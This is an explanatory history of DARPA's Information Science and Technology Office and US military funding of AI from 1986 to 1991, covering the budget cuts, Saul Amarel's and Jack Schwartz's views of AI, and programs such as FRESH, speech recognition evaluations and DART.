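# DARPA's Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO) and US military funding of AI, 1986–1991

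## What did ISTO's AI money buy under Saul Amarel?

The Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO) was the part of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that paid for most of the agency's computing and AI research from 1986 to 1991. DARPA pays outside researchers to do high-risk work for the US military. It created ISTO in spring 1986 by merging its computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), with its Engineering Applications Office, which ran military applications. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher from Rutgers University, had taken over IPTO in September 1985. He became ISTO's first director and left in the fall of 1987. DARPA was then the main American funder of AI research, but the surviving figures do not show that ISTO itself provided most of the federal money.

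### DARPA's share of federal AI money

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reprints Nance Goldstein's tables of federal AI funding by agency. In 1987 DARPA spent $44 million on basic AI research and $135.5 million on applied work, together 70 percent of the federal total of $257 million. In 1988 it spent $187 million of $274 million, or 68 percent. It paid for about four fifths of the applied work in both years. Its share of basic research was smaller, falling from half in 1987 to 42 percent in 1988 as its own basic research spending fell and civilian agencies spent more.

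Goldstein's totals use a broad definition of AI, though. The tables come in two versions, with and without Strategic Computing, DARPA's ten-year program to build intelligent machines. For 1986 the two versions differ by $116 million, the full amount DARPA had allotted to the program that year, including its work on chips and on parallel computers, machines in which many processors work on one problem at once. Without Strategic Computing, DARPA's share drops to 53 percent in 1987 and 45 percent in 1988. Part of the program was clearly AI, so the true share lies between the two versions' figures, from roughly half to 70 percent.

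ISTO's 1987 budget for AI and robotics, including Strategic Computing money, was $47 million. That is less than a fifth of Goldstein's full federal total and less than a third of the total without Strategic Computing. The comparison is rough because ISTO's budget lines and Goldstein's tables define AI differently, and ISTO also ran military applications that used AI. Still, ISTO's share would reach half only if a great deal of its other spending counted as AI.

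The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* reports that the federal government paid for 75 percent of American AI research between 1989 and 1994, about $150 million a year, and that over 80 percent of that came from the Defense Department. Goldstein's figures put the Defense Department's share at 86 percent in 1987. This dependence on military money left the field exposed when the military budget tightened.

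### The cuts of 1986

Amarel agreed to come to Washington only after a senior DARPA official promised to fund the computing office at $192 million. He never got that much. Congress, worried about deficits after several years of military expansion, cut defense research spending, and DARPA lost $47.5 million. Then, in December 1985, President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic, across-the-board cuts to balance the federal budget. For fiscal 1986, already under way, the law required $11.7 billion in savings, half of it from the Defense Department. Reagan exempted military personnel and the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program, so the rest of the department had to absorb their share of the cuts.

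DARPA's technical offices lost $121 million at once. The research offices lost an average of 27 percent, while the offices closest to weapons development did far better. The two computing offices that were about to become ISTO accounted for 62 percent of the loss.

The lopsided result, which an across-the-board law does not explain, probably reflects the preferences of DARPA's leaders. James Tegnalia, the acting director when Amarel arrived, cared more about weapons than computers and began holding back computing money almost immediately. He put off a decision on a computer-vision proposal from Columbia University, saying, "I think we have too much in that area now!" In January 1986 the director's office was still withholding $5.5 million that DARPA had budgeted for Strategic Computing. It later took money from the computing budget for projects such as a congressionally mandated $40 million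 program on tank armor and anti-tank weapons. Robert Duncan, the permanent director, favored the National Aerospace Plane, a craft meant to fly into the stratosphere and perhaps into orbit. It cost $100 million in 1987, almost as much as the $102.3 million that all of Strategic Computing received that year.

The losses inside the computing budget were uneven too:

| Budget line ($ million) | Early 1986 | Mid-1986 | 1987 |
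|---|---|---|---|
| The two merging offices, then ISTO | 244.5 | 169.4 | – |
| Their part of Strategic Computing | 123.5 | 83.4 | – |
| Strategic Computing: AI research | 21.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| Strategic Computing: parallel computers | nearly 40 | under 25 | 20.7 |

The budget crisis of 1986 mainly hurt the people building machines. The merged offices lost 31 percent of their money in half a year. Parallel computing lost almost half of its funding, while AI research within Strategic Computing lost 8 percent and by 1987 had more money than before the cuts.

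The program managers, who chose and oversaw the contracts, handled the cuts in different ways. Those in AI cut all their projects equally, so that Carnegie Mellon University, for example, acquired one autonomous vehicle instead of five. Stephen Squires, who ran parallel computing, cut selectively. He reduced work on prototype machines by less than 4 percent and everything else, mostly general-purpose software, programming tools and performance modeling, by 86 percent. He ended the defense contractors' projects first, unless another part of the Defense Department had a stake in them, then the weaker industrial projects and finally the weaker academic ones. The projects he ended included two experimental machines at Columbia. Squires also got $15.2 million in fiscal 1987 from the missile-defense program that Reagan had spared, in exchange for helping that program with its troubled computing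 research.

Squires's choices kept the most advanced machines on schedule, but AI work still absorbed part of the shortfall. DARPA bought far fewer prototypes than planned, so programmers had little to write parallel software on, and some military applications never received the expected parallel machines. This was a serious problem for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving scout for the Army. Planners thought it would need a computer capable of 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, according to a Good Science Project essay on Strategic Computing's military customers. Conventional machines of the time managed 30 or 40 million.

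### Amarel's doubts about general-purpose AI

Amarel also wanted the money spent differently. The planners of Strategic Computing had hoped for generic AI, such as a vision system or an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) that DARPA could build for one job and then adapt to many others. By 1986 this looked too ambitious, since a vision system that could steer a vehicle would probably be of little use on an assembly line. "There's no single universal mechanism for problem solving," Amarel said later. The right method depended on what one knew about a problem and how one represented that knowledge.

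Amarel therefore gave less weight to expert-system shells, the reusable tools for which DARPA had already placed contracts, and more to designs suited to particular classes of problem. He still encouraged tools that would help engineers adapt a design from one problem to the next, a more modest aim than building a single system for everything.

Later writing on expert systems mostly supports Amarel's view. Richard Fikes and Tom Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, write that researchers quickly ran into the limits of simple if-then rules. A rule had the same form whether it recorded a definition, a cause, a statistical correlation or a chance association, so a program that used only such rules could not tell these apart. The National Research Council adds that many companies found their expert systems brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make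 one obsolete. Other companies reported substantial savings, and the Council concluded, much as Amarel did, that the systems helped people who understood how narrow the systems were.

His second complaint was about how DARPA divided the work. In computer vision, eleven subcontractors were each developing part of a system. Carnegie Mellon was supposed to assemble the parts and deliver the system to Martin Marietta, the aerospace company building the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Amarel had little faith in these handovers and thought one contractor should develop a whole system, with the others working directly on it. He encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on its own test vehicle, the NavLab, and to stop worrying about technology from elsewhere. This helped the NavLab much more than it helped the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which still needed the assembled vision system.

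Amarel thought DARPA was putting too much effort into parallel computing hardware and too little into algorithms, compilers and system software. He particularly wanted parallel software for vision, language and speech. When the budget was cut, Squires protected the hardware and gave up most of the software, roughly the opposite of what Amarel had asked for.

### What worked by 1987

The clearest success was the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), a Navy system at Pearl Harbor. It monitored the readiness of ships in the Pacific Fleet and helped staff decide which to assign where. By 1987 an enhanced version did in 90 minutes work that usually took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely.

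That tenfold gain is easier to believe than most laboratory results because of how DARPA and the Navy developed FRESH. They set up a test bed near the fleet's operational headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received, but isolated it so that mistakes could not affect real operations. Experienced officers and technicians tried each version, and the developers revised it in response. The developers installed the first prototype in June 1986 and demonstrated it two months later. Staff could question the system in their own working terms through IRUS, a language program that knew about 5,000 words, including ship names and naval jargon. The Good Science Project points out that the Navy did not need a separate installation afterward, because the system was already running on its premises. But FRESH was only the first of five cooperating expert systems planned. Work on the second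 began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the other three had not started when Amarel left.

Under a companion project, the Navy installed an expert system called the Combat Action Team (CAT) on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. Exercises in May convinced officers that it was useful, and the carrier took an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific, although CAT could not yet keep up with events in real time.

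Much of the information CAT needed was classified, but the Carnegie Mellon researchers who built it did not have security clearances, and many did not want them. They guessed what kind of information the Navy would use, invented data to match, and built the next version around that data. Twice a year they sent the system to the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, where staff added the real information. The Navy removed the classified material before returning the system, so the researchers could not see what information their program had used, or how.

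The Good Science Project considers this a minor drawback compared with the benefit of having such capable people on the project, and the Navy reduced the problem by sending its own staff to Pittsburgh for long stays. It was still an awkward way to build an expert system, because such a program is only as good as its rules and CAT's developers could not read the most important ones.

Speech recognition produced the most measurable progress in the research program. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognized 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy. It ran on a parallel computer at ten times real time, taking ten seconds to process one second of speech. The Good Science Project says instead that the system ran in real time, possibly because "ten times real time" is easy to misread as a measure of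 speed.

DARPA's advisers had also set a target of a thousand words for an earlier speech program in 1971, and that target allowed for a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. The earlier program ended in a dispute over whether the best system had met its goals, because nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start. Under Strategic Computing, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Regular evaluations on common material showed which techniques worked, and laboratories quickly copied the best of them. The National Research Council notes that the common tests may have narrowed the range of approaches that researchers tried. Speech systems also still fell far short of the original plan for Strategic Computing, which called for real-time recognition of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place. Texas Instruments had a 200-word system on F-16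 fighters for pilots to test.

The vehicles were the furthest from meeting their goals. DARPA wanted the Autonomous Land Vehicle to drive itself more than 30 miles, at up to almost 40 miles per hour, while avoiding obstacles missing from its route plan. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official behind the military applications, had asked vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable, found their answers too timid and added about 20 percent. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Even so, the schedule slipped in 1986. Martin Marietta overhauled the vehicle and prepared new computers and software, and the vehicle passed its obstacle-avoidance tests with them in 1987. Engineers also moved parts of its vision and reasoning systems to two remotely operated vehicles, which ran successfully at the Denver test site. The NavLab could drive up and down Schenley Park in Pittsburgh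 at low speed.

These were real advances on a hard problem, but they did not bring the vehicle close to being a battlefield scout. The Army saw no urgent need for a robotic vehicle and did not commit money to its early development, whereas the Navy had helped pay for its battle-management systems and had assigned its own officers to work on them. FRESH also had an easier task, because it worked from reports about ships and did not have to interpret camera images.

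DARPA had started with three applications: the land vehicle, the Navy's battle-management systems and an assistant for fighter pilots. It had since added four more, including a planning system for the Army, two programs for finding targets in radar images and reconnaissance photographs, and a set of self-guiding weapons. It planned the new applications with a better idea of what AI could deliver, but they took money from a program that was already short of it.

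When Amarel returned to Rutgers in the fall of 1987, Strategic Computing had 153 projects under way at 91 institutions. A year later, DARPA estimated that the program had helped 120 students earn master's degrees in computer science and 100 earn doctorates. Amarel had come to make the program's parts work together, but he spent much of his two years defending the budget, and individual program managers ended up deciding what to save.

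## Why did Jack Schwartz cut AI, and how deep were the cuts?

Jack Schwartz, a New York University mathematician who had moved into computer science, succeeded Amarel as director of ISTO in September 1987. Within two years he had cut the office's spending on AI and robotics by about a third. Schwartz had not wanted the job. He had been helping Craig Fields, DARPA's chief scientist, look for a new director, and agreed to serve as a favor when Fields's candidate backed out. He knew Strategic Computing well because he had sat on its advisory committee and had asked DARPA for money to help build a parallel computer at his university.

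### Schwartz's case against the AI of his day

Schwartz had set out his doubts before he took office, in an essay called "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence." *AI REDACTED* (Chan, 2021), an art project that uses the essay as its text, dates it to 1986. Schwartz also prepared a version for a 1987 encyclopedia of AI.

Many AI researchers hoped to find general principles by which a machine could organize its own knowledge in any field. Schwartz argued that nobody had yet demonstrated "any unifying principles of self organization," and that AI's applications were a collection of separate ideas, each adapted to its own task. Expert systems became useful when their builders narrowed the problem, and he attributed that usefulness to "clever specialized programming." He thought researchers might have to build many separate systems, each imitating one kind of reasoning in a case narrow enough to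 handle efficiently. If he was right, the general-purpose expert-system tools that DARPA had ordered were out of reach.

Amarel had shared the doubts about general-purpose tools but kept raising the budget for expert systems. Schwartz was more pessimistic because he thought the existing methods did not scale. A program that searches through possible moves or plans may work on a small problem but fail on a larger one, because the number of combinations grows explosively. Computers were too slow to compensate, and he did not believe that a crash program could produce better ideas. He compared the effort to trying to row to the moon, which can be reached, but not by adding more rowers. Unlike philosophical critics such as Hubert Dreyfus, he thought AI was possible in principle, but not ready for a large investment.

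John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disputed much of this in December 1987. His *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* first challenges the idea that AI would advance mainly by picking out sharp mathematical problems and solving them. McCarthy's counterexample was chess, where the program Hitech had recently won the Pennsylvania championship against human players. Chess programs relied on alpha-beta search, which stops examining a position once it is clear that one player already has a better option elsewhere. A program that tries the most promising moves first has to examine only about the square root of the number of positions it would otherwise face. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had analyzed the method mathematically, but he assumed that the moves came in random order, which McCarthy thought missed almost the whole point. Programmers had found the useful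 tricks for ordering moves by working on chess itself.

McCarthy also thought that Schwartz had misidentified the bottleneck. In McCarthy's view, programs failed mainly because their builders did not know how to express common sense and specialized knowledge in a form a computer could use, and speed was a lesser problem. His example was MYCIN, a medical expert system that Schwartz had also criticized.

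Both men therefore believed that AI lacked important ideas, but their disagreement mattered for the budget. If McCarthy was right, faster computers would not supply those ideas, and work on representing knowledge, the core of expert-system research, deserved more support.

Schwartz estimated the shortage of computing power in *The New Connectionism*, an essay in the winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus*. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons and that imitating each one takes roughly 10 million arithmetic operations per second. Imitating the whole brain neuron by neuron would then take about a billion billion operations per second, a million times what he expected from the largest supercomputers of the next decade. He stressed that this estimate was rough, and added that far less computing power might be enough if somebody worked out what the brain was computing.

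The same essay was skeptical of computers modeled on the brain because so little was known about how the brain works. Yet there was already some evidence that neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, could learn without hand-written rules. Cowan and Sharp's *Neural Nets and Artificial Intelligence*, in the same issue, described backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce the network's errors. One network trained this way, NETtalk, learned to read text aloud with 95 percent accuracy on about 1,000 words of a child's speech, and 78 percent on a further passage with many new words. Cowan and Sharp warned that success on small problems might not carry over to large ones.

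Developers still use backpropagation to train the leading AI models of 2026, which have far more computing power and better network designs than anyone had in 1988. Schwartz was right that both were missing. His expectation that AI would need many specialized systems looks much weaker, since a single model can now converse, write software and interpret images.

### Swimmers and surfers

Schwartz also disagreed with his predecessors about what a funding agency could achieve. He called their approach the "swimmer model," after a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles toward it regardless of the currents. DARPA had done this in 1983 when it chose machine intelligence as the goal of Strategic Computing. Schwartz thought the agency had sold that goal to Congress during a panic over Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers.

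Schwartz preferred the "surfer model," in which an agency watches for a technology already advancing quickly and funds it. ISTO's budget was small by the standards of the computer industry. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. He concluded that government programs could make a difference only where a little money would have a large effect. In the late 1980s he saw that opportunity in parallel computing, a field in which he had done research.

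The history of speech recognition partly supports this approach. DARPA stopped funding speech research in 1976 because progress seemed too slow. In 1978 and 1979, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT found that speech sounds were much easier to analyze than experts had believed, and DARPA's later funding produced rapid gains. But someone had to support those researchers while DARPA waited. A funder that always waits for signs of progress depends on others to pay for the early, unpromising years, and DARPA existed largely to fund such risky work. By some estimates, as many as 85 percent of its projects failed.

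### The contractor reviews

Before Schwartz visited Carnegie Mellon, he asked its researchers to show what they had achieved in their first three years of Strategic Computing funding. Allen Newell and Raj Reddy, two of the best-known figures in AI, led a half-hour briefing with measurements of progress in speech recognition, autonomous navigation and language processing. Schwartz replied that he saw no improvement at all. When the researchers asked what he meant, he said he "didn't see any new ideas," and he wrote an unfavorable evaluation. One of those present concluded that the university would have failed whatever it had shown him.

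On the West Coast, Schwartz took over a hotel dining hall and sat at one end with Robert Simpson, one of ISTO's two AI program managers. The lead researcher on each contract stood alone at the far end and had fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. Richard Fikes, who led the DARPA-funded research at the expert-system company IntelliCorp, called the process "Kafkaesque" and was sure Schwartz had come to kill the programs. Frederick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge, another expert-system company, remembered him arriving with "his knife out."

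Contractors were used to gentler reviews. Allen Sears, the other AI program manager, gathered them about twice a year, often at a resort, where each reported to the whole group. The researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of him, so Sears had to judge the work partly from how nervous a speaker looked and how the audience reacted. It was reasonable to want a tougher review, but fifteen minutes is very little time to assess a project that has run for years.

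Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford scientist often called the father of expert systems, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly, and the two stayed friendly. His account is somewhat more credible because he had helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp and so had reason to resent the cuts.

Schwartz's judgment of the work at Carnegie Mellon is harder to defend. The university's speech system had improved by any ordinary measure, even if the ideas behind it were not new. Schwartz was also more generous in his budgets than in his review, later giving more money to speech research and to the NavLab.

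### What he cut and what he kept

Schwartz treated ISTO's basic program, which was its ordinary research budget, and its Strategic Computing money as a single budget. Across both, funding for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987, Amarel's last year, to less than $31 million in 1989, a drop of at least 34 percent. Funding for expert systems fell by an even larger share, 42 percent, from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Amarel had raised it from $3.6 million in 1986, so Schwartz's cuts left it below its level before the increase.

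The basic AI program, counted separately, received $21.8 million, apparently in 1989. This was 29 percent less than the $30.6 million ISTO had planned and about 37 percent less than the program had received the previous year.

Schwartz made these cuts because he wanted to spend the money on other things, and Fields strongly supported him. AI research had fared better than parallel computing after the across-the-board cuts of 1986. A general shortage of money does not explain the new cuts, because the budget for Strategic Computing as a whole rose by almost $30 million in 1988, to $132 million, though it fell to just below $100 million by 1990.

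The largest program Schwartz cut was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which he had eliminated by the summer of 1988. Its prospects were already poor. A plan drafted in 1987 had dropped some of the most ambitious goals for computer vision, including reconnaissance in changing surroundings and three-dimensional vision at a trillion instructions per second. Consistent with Schwartz's diagnosis, researchers could get images into a computer quickly enough but had no algorithms that could interpret them as fast and as accurately as a person.

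He also phased out SCORPIUS, a system for finding targets in reconnaissance photographs, whose funding was down to $1 million in 1989 and due to end by 1990. He spared the Army's battle-planning system, partly because the Army was enthusiastic about it and would soon take it over. Spending on a program in advanced battle management was rising.

Schwartz started three new lines of AI research as well:

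- **Neural modeling** drew on neuroscience and on the revival of neural networks, in spite of his doubts about building computers to imitate the brain.
- **Machine learning** covered neural networks and case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one.
- **Computational logic** included tests for measuring progress in different parts of AI, and work on using AI techniques in ordinary software.

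These programs are good evidence that Schwartz meant what he said about new ideas, because a director who only wanted to get rid of AI would have had no reason to start them.

### The program managers' defense

Simpson and Sears tried to protect the field from inside the agency. Reddy described their "call for help" of November 1987 in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (1988). DARPA's leaders wanted to know what AI had accomplished, how to measure its progress, what breakthroughs the next decade might bring and how much they would cost, and the two managers needed answers quickly. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, had asked AI researchers much the same questions.

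In his address, Reddy defended AI as a science, pointing to the insights and theoretical foundations produced by thirty years of "stable, sustained, systematic explorations." Simpson argued that AI was useful, and compiled a list of more than eighty AI systems that were in operation or had reached the prototype stage. He liked to say that the price of a single B-1 or B-2 bomber would pay for a decade of AI research.

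Simpson's list of eighty systems showed that AI had produced results, but it was a weaker answer to Schwartz's objection. Schwartz accepted that specialized programs could work but complained that they rested on no common principle, and a list of eighty separate systems could even support that complaint. The arguments did not change his mind, and Fields pressed him to cut further, although Fields later restored much of the funding for basic AI research.

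### Teknowledge and IntelliCorp

DARPA's contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp are the best test of Schwartz's case, because both companies had promised the kind of general tool he thought impossible. Each was to build an expert-system shell that customers could load with their own rules. Strategic Computing's planners wanted groups of cooperating expert systems with 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules per second.

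IntelliCorp already sold a shell called KEE. It undertook to build a much more powerful tool that could do all of the following:

- compare several hypothetical situations;
- fall back on default assumptions when information was missing;
- plan and schedule its own work;
- keep track of which conclusions depended on which assumptions, and explain how it had reached them.

Researchers had worked on each of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them all in a single program.

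Teknowledge proposed ABE, a layer of software that would organize other programs and pass information between them, even if they used different languages. DARPA initially budgeted $1.8 million for two years of work. In October 1986 Sears asked for another $5.4 million to continue it for two more years, and he won a renewal for IntelliCorp too, despite that year's budget crisis. DARPA was gambling on two young companies, but their proposals were the best it had received.

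Neither company delivered a general tool. Teknowledge finished a first prototype of ABE in 1987, but the full system was late and lacked much of what the company had promised. Developers used ABE to prototype a program that let the commander of the Pacific Fleet compare naval strategies, and to model and assemble the Pilot's Associate, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Teknowledge could not sell ABE commercially. IntelliCorp built a demonstration system that included substantial parts of the planned design, and added several of its features to KEE, including the handling of hypothetical situations. Military contractors used both companies' software but had to write much of what they needed themselves.

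Schwartz's cuts explain only part of this. He let the existing contracts continue but refused to fund them in full or renew them, and he required the companies to finish by the end of fiscal 1990. The uncertainty hurt IntelliCorp most. Fikes left in October 1987, a month after Schwartz took office, to look for steadier funding at Stanford. Without him, the researchers worked on their own parts of the problem, and nobody made the parts fit together.

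But even by 1986, when DARPA renewed the contracts, neither company had come close to a general tool. Teknowledge's research division was inexperienced with software this complicated, and its work stalled. ABE was written in Lisp, the main programming language of AI. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, was demanding the more widely used C, but the company's second contract did not allow it to spend DARPA's money on the translation.

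Expectations for the whole field were falling too. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Hayes-Roth gave the goal as 10,000 rules or more, a third of the original figure. In his 1992 revision, he made no forecast of speed and said researchers still had no theory of how to enlarge such systems while keeping their behavior understandable. A year later he wrote that the existing technology "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence."

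That is close to what Schwartz had argued, and it comes from a man whose project Schwartz had cut. More money might have given DARPA better versions of ABE and KEE, but it probably would not have produced the general tool, because its builders did not know how to make the pieces work together.

### Did the cuts cause the AI winter?

Under Schwartz, ISTO's AI program kept almost two thirds of its money and gained some new lines of research. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, charged that he had "eviscerated" the field. That word is too strong for the program as a whole, though it fits the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which he eliminated, and perhaps the expert-system shells.

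The claim that Schwartz caused the AI winter, the sharp fall in money for AI and interest in it that began in the late 1980s, is weaker still. AI researchers were worrying about one before ISTO existed. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case, which he thought unlikely, in which Strategic Computing collapsed, every start-up failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected the trouble to begin in business: large companies would hire people with little training in AI, lose patience with the results and complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. Ronald Ohlander, who then managed AI research at DARPA, was more hopeful and said that government funding, once started, would probably continue for a while.

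Schank was right that business would turn against AI first. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI programs, was already collapsing when Schwartz arrived, as customers switched to more powerful general-purpose workstations. Start-ups were also releasing products more slowly than their investors expected. ISTO's budget could not have caused either problem, and both helped shape the skepticism Schwartz brought to Washington.

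Between 1987 and 1989, ISTO's annual spending on AI and robotics fell by a little over $16 million, or about 6 percent of all federal AI spending in 1987 by Goldstein's broad count. The share would be larger under a narrower definition of AI, but most of the government's AI spending would still be unaffected by these cuts. The commercial market was larger than federal spending. In 1994, after the worst of the slump, the Commerce Department put worldwide sales of AI systems at about $900 million a year, two thirds of it in North America.

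The cuts did more damage than their size suggests because, as the National Research Council points out, AI had grown largely on public money. A company that was losing its private customers could not easily replace a DARPA contract. Teknowledge closed its research division when its DARPA contract ran out and went back to consulting and writing custom software.

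## What happened to the AI money and the office after Schwartz?

Schwartz left DARPA in September 1989. Craig Fields, who had pressed him to cut AI, had become the agency's director a few months earlier. Fields and the next head of ISTO, Barry Boehm, restored much of the AI funding but expected more modest results than the planners of Strategic Computing had promised. In June 1991 DARPA split ISTO into two offices, one for AI and software and the other for computers.

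### Fields, Boehm and the narrower aims

With ISTO's money now in a single budget, Fields feared that Congress would conclude DARPA was "being paid twice" for the same AI research. He made Schwartz keep Strategic Computing as a distinct program and, in 1989, put Squires in charge of it. Squires was due to write the program's annual report that spring, but instead he wrote a plan for a second phase from 1990 to 1995.

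The original plan showed Strategic Computing as a pyramid, with machine intelligence as a separate layer. In a new plan that DARPA never released, Squires moved machine intelligence under the general heading of "software." He still hoped that parallel computers would lead to machine intelligence, but DARPA's more immediate aim was now to write programs that used the new machines on practical problems. Squires also wanted every project to have a customer, who could be another developer or the final user. For example, a chip designer might want a new design tool, a computer builder might want the resulting chip, and a soldier or physicist might want the finished computer.

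Boehm, a software engineer from the aerospace company TRW, took over ISTO in November 1989. He had been skeptical of AI, but Feigenbaum, McCarthy, Schank and other leaders of the field visited him and convinced him that AI might not survive without DARPA. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but AI did get most of its public money from the Defense Department. With Fields's approval, Boehm restored the funding that Schwartz had cut. He had the money to do this because funding for Strategic Computing was still strong and some of its expensive applications were ending.

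The recovery did not last for basic research. The National Research Council reports that DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic work on AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. An applied program in intelligent systems and software received roughly $60 million in 1995. Total US spending on AI research, however, stayed just above $200 million a year from 1990, according to the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*.

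Boehm's new applications were small and specific. RADIUS, for example, called up images and helped intelligence analysts study them, whereas SCORPIUS was supposed to find targets by itself. TIPSTER applied language-processing methods to the documents an intelligence agency receives.

Narrower aims could also damage a project, as happened with the Pilot's Associate, a cockpit assistant. A team led by Lockheed demonstrated it impressively in March 1988. DARPA then ordered the Air Force to stop experimenting and deliver a product that would run on available computers in an existing aircraft. The engineers chose a more conservative design to make it run fast enough. Officials called the final version, shown in June 1992, an "unqualified success," but Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. No such system had entered regular service by the end of the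 decade.

### Testing every speech system on the same data

DARPA's speech program suited the new approach much better. Charles Wayne, who had managed it since 1988, oversaw fourteen projects at eleven institutions. He built a standard library of recorded speech for testing the systems. At annual meetings, which Boehm called "bake-offs," DARPA gave every team the same samples to run through its system, so no team could improve its score by choosing clearer speakers or easier sentences. The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or wrongly added, divided by the number of words actually spoken.

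The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, helped run the evaluations. Groups outside DARPA's program, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, also took part.

By the fall of 1989, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system could recognize a 1,000-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, in close to real time. The main gain since 1987 was speed, as accuracy had barely changed.

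Dragon Systems, a DARPA contractor, developed Dragon Dictate. Once it had adapted to a speaker, it could handle a 30,000-word vocabulary at 30 words a minute, but the speaker had to pause between words. Systems in the program still could not cope with noisy, stressful conditions or natural grammar. Wayne's next target was to understand spontaneous speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, in real time, by 1993.

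Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne with restarting American funding in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation, and say that no other kind of program could have been funded at the time. This goes too far, since DARPA had returned to large-scale speech research in 1984 and ISTO went on funding other kinds of AI. Their claim about his influence is better supported, since shared tasks and public rankings are now common in speech, language, computer vision and machine learning. The tests also provided a way to measure progress, which DARPA's leaders had asked AI researchers about in 1987.

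### DART and the claim that it repaid thirty years of research

The best-known product of this period was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped the military plan transport for large deployments. Planners had to work out which ships and aircraft were available, how to load and route them, and where delays would occur. They did most of this by hand, and Steve Cross, the ISTO program manager responsible for DART, compared the planners to "monks transcribing manuscripts by candlelight." A major move could take weeks to plan.

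DART combined a database with expert-system routines. As *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* explains, people still wrote the plans, and DART checked whether the available transport could carry them out. DART routinely cut this check from four days to hours, so planners had time to revise a plan and check it again. The military used DART in 1990 to move the Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Fikes and Garvey call it the first major operational military deployment of AI, although the Navy was already using FRESH.

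DART is famous mainly for the claim that it repaid thirty years of government spending on AI. The Commerce Department made an early version of this claim in its August 1994 assessment, writing that DART had "reportedly" more than offset everything DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous thirty years. The department did not say who had reported this.

Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites the Commerce Department as the source but drops the word "reportedly" and extends the claim from DARPA's spending to all US government investment in AI. Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, refers only to DARPA's investment and says that DARPA itself reported the result. DARPA is therefore the most likely origin of the claim, and it had good reason to publicize a success. Tate and Waltz were not neutral either. Tate was introducing a volume of research from the $66 million planning program that had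 produced DART, and Waltz had spent nine years at Thinking Machines, a computer company that DARPA supported.

None of these three accounts gives an amount saved, an amount spent or a method of comparing them. In Goldstein's tables, DARPA's basic AI research comes to $177 million for 1984 to 1988, or $735 million with applied work, including all of Strategic Computing. To repay thirty years of spending, DART would have had to save at least several hundred million dollars on a single campaign. A tool that improved the use of ships and aircraft on that scale could have saved a lot of money, but the claim is only an assertion without an estimate of what the deployment would have cost under the old methods.

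### Faster computers for scientists

While Boehm was rebuilding the AI program, Squires was moving parallel computing away from AI. In the fall of 1987 he and his colleagues began planning a machine that could perform a trillion operations per second, which they hoped to build within five years. Squires decided that the least risky design would use a thousand processors, each performing a billion operations per second. By 1988 he wanted more than $1.1 billion over seven years, more than Strategic Computing spent on everything in a decade. His budget for developing parallel machines remained at around $20 million a year.

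Scientists and engineers were short of computing power, which offered a way to get the money. Officials also worried that Japan would take over the supercomputer market. In June 1987 Amarel, then still at ISTO, presented the White House science adviser with a proposal for a national computing program he had developed with Squires and another ISTO official, William Scherlis. The White House science office turned this and a proposal for a research network into a federal strategy, with Squires as executive secretary of the report. The strategy called for $1.74 billion in new money over five years. It resembled Strategic Computing in many ways, but left out AI and emphasized networks.

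A more detailed plan in September 1989 gave the Defense Department the lead in developing the machines and set out "grand challenges" for them, such as predicting the weather and climate, designing drugs and studying nuclear fusion. The main goal was now speed, and the planners had chosen problems that needed it.

Many of these problems were also easier to run on parallel machines. A weather program can divide the atmosphere into blocks and give each processor some of them, with neighboring processors exchanging results. In much of the AI that DARPA was funding, each step depended on the one before, so most of the processors would have been idle. Neural networks are far easier to divide this way, but DARPA had only recently begun to support them again.

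The machines improved quickly. In May 1991 a 128-processor version of Intel's Touchstone Delta, which DARPA had helped pay for, reached 8.6 billion operations per second, a record at the time. Squires's goal was still more than a hundred times that speed.

### The split of June 1991

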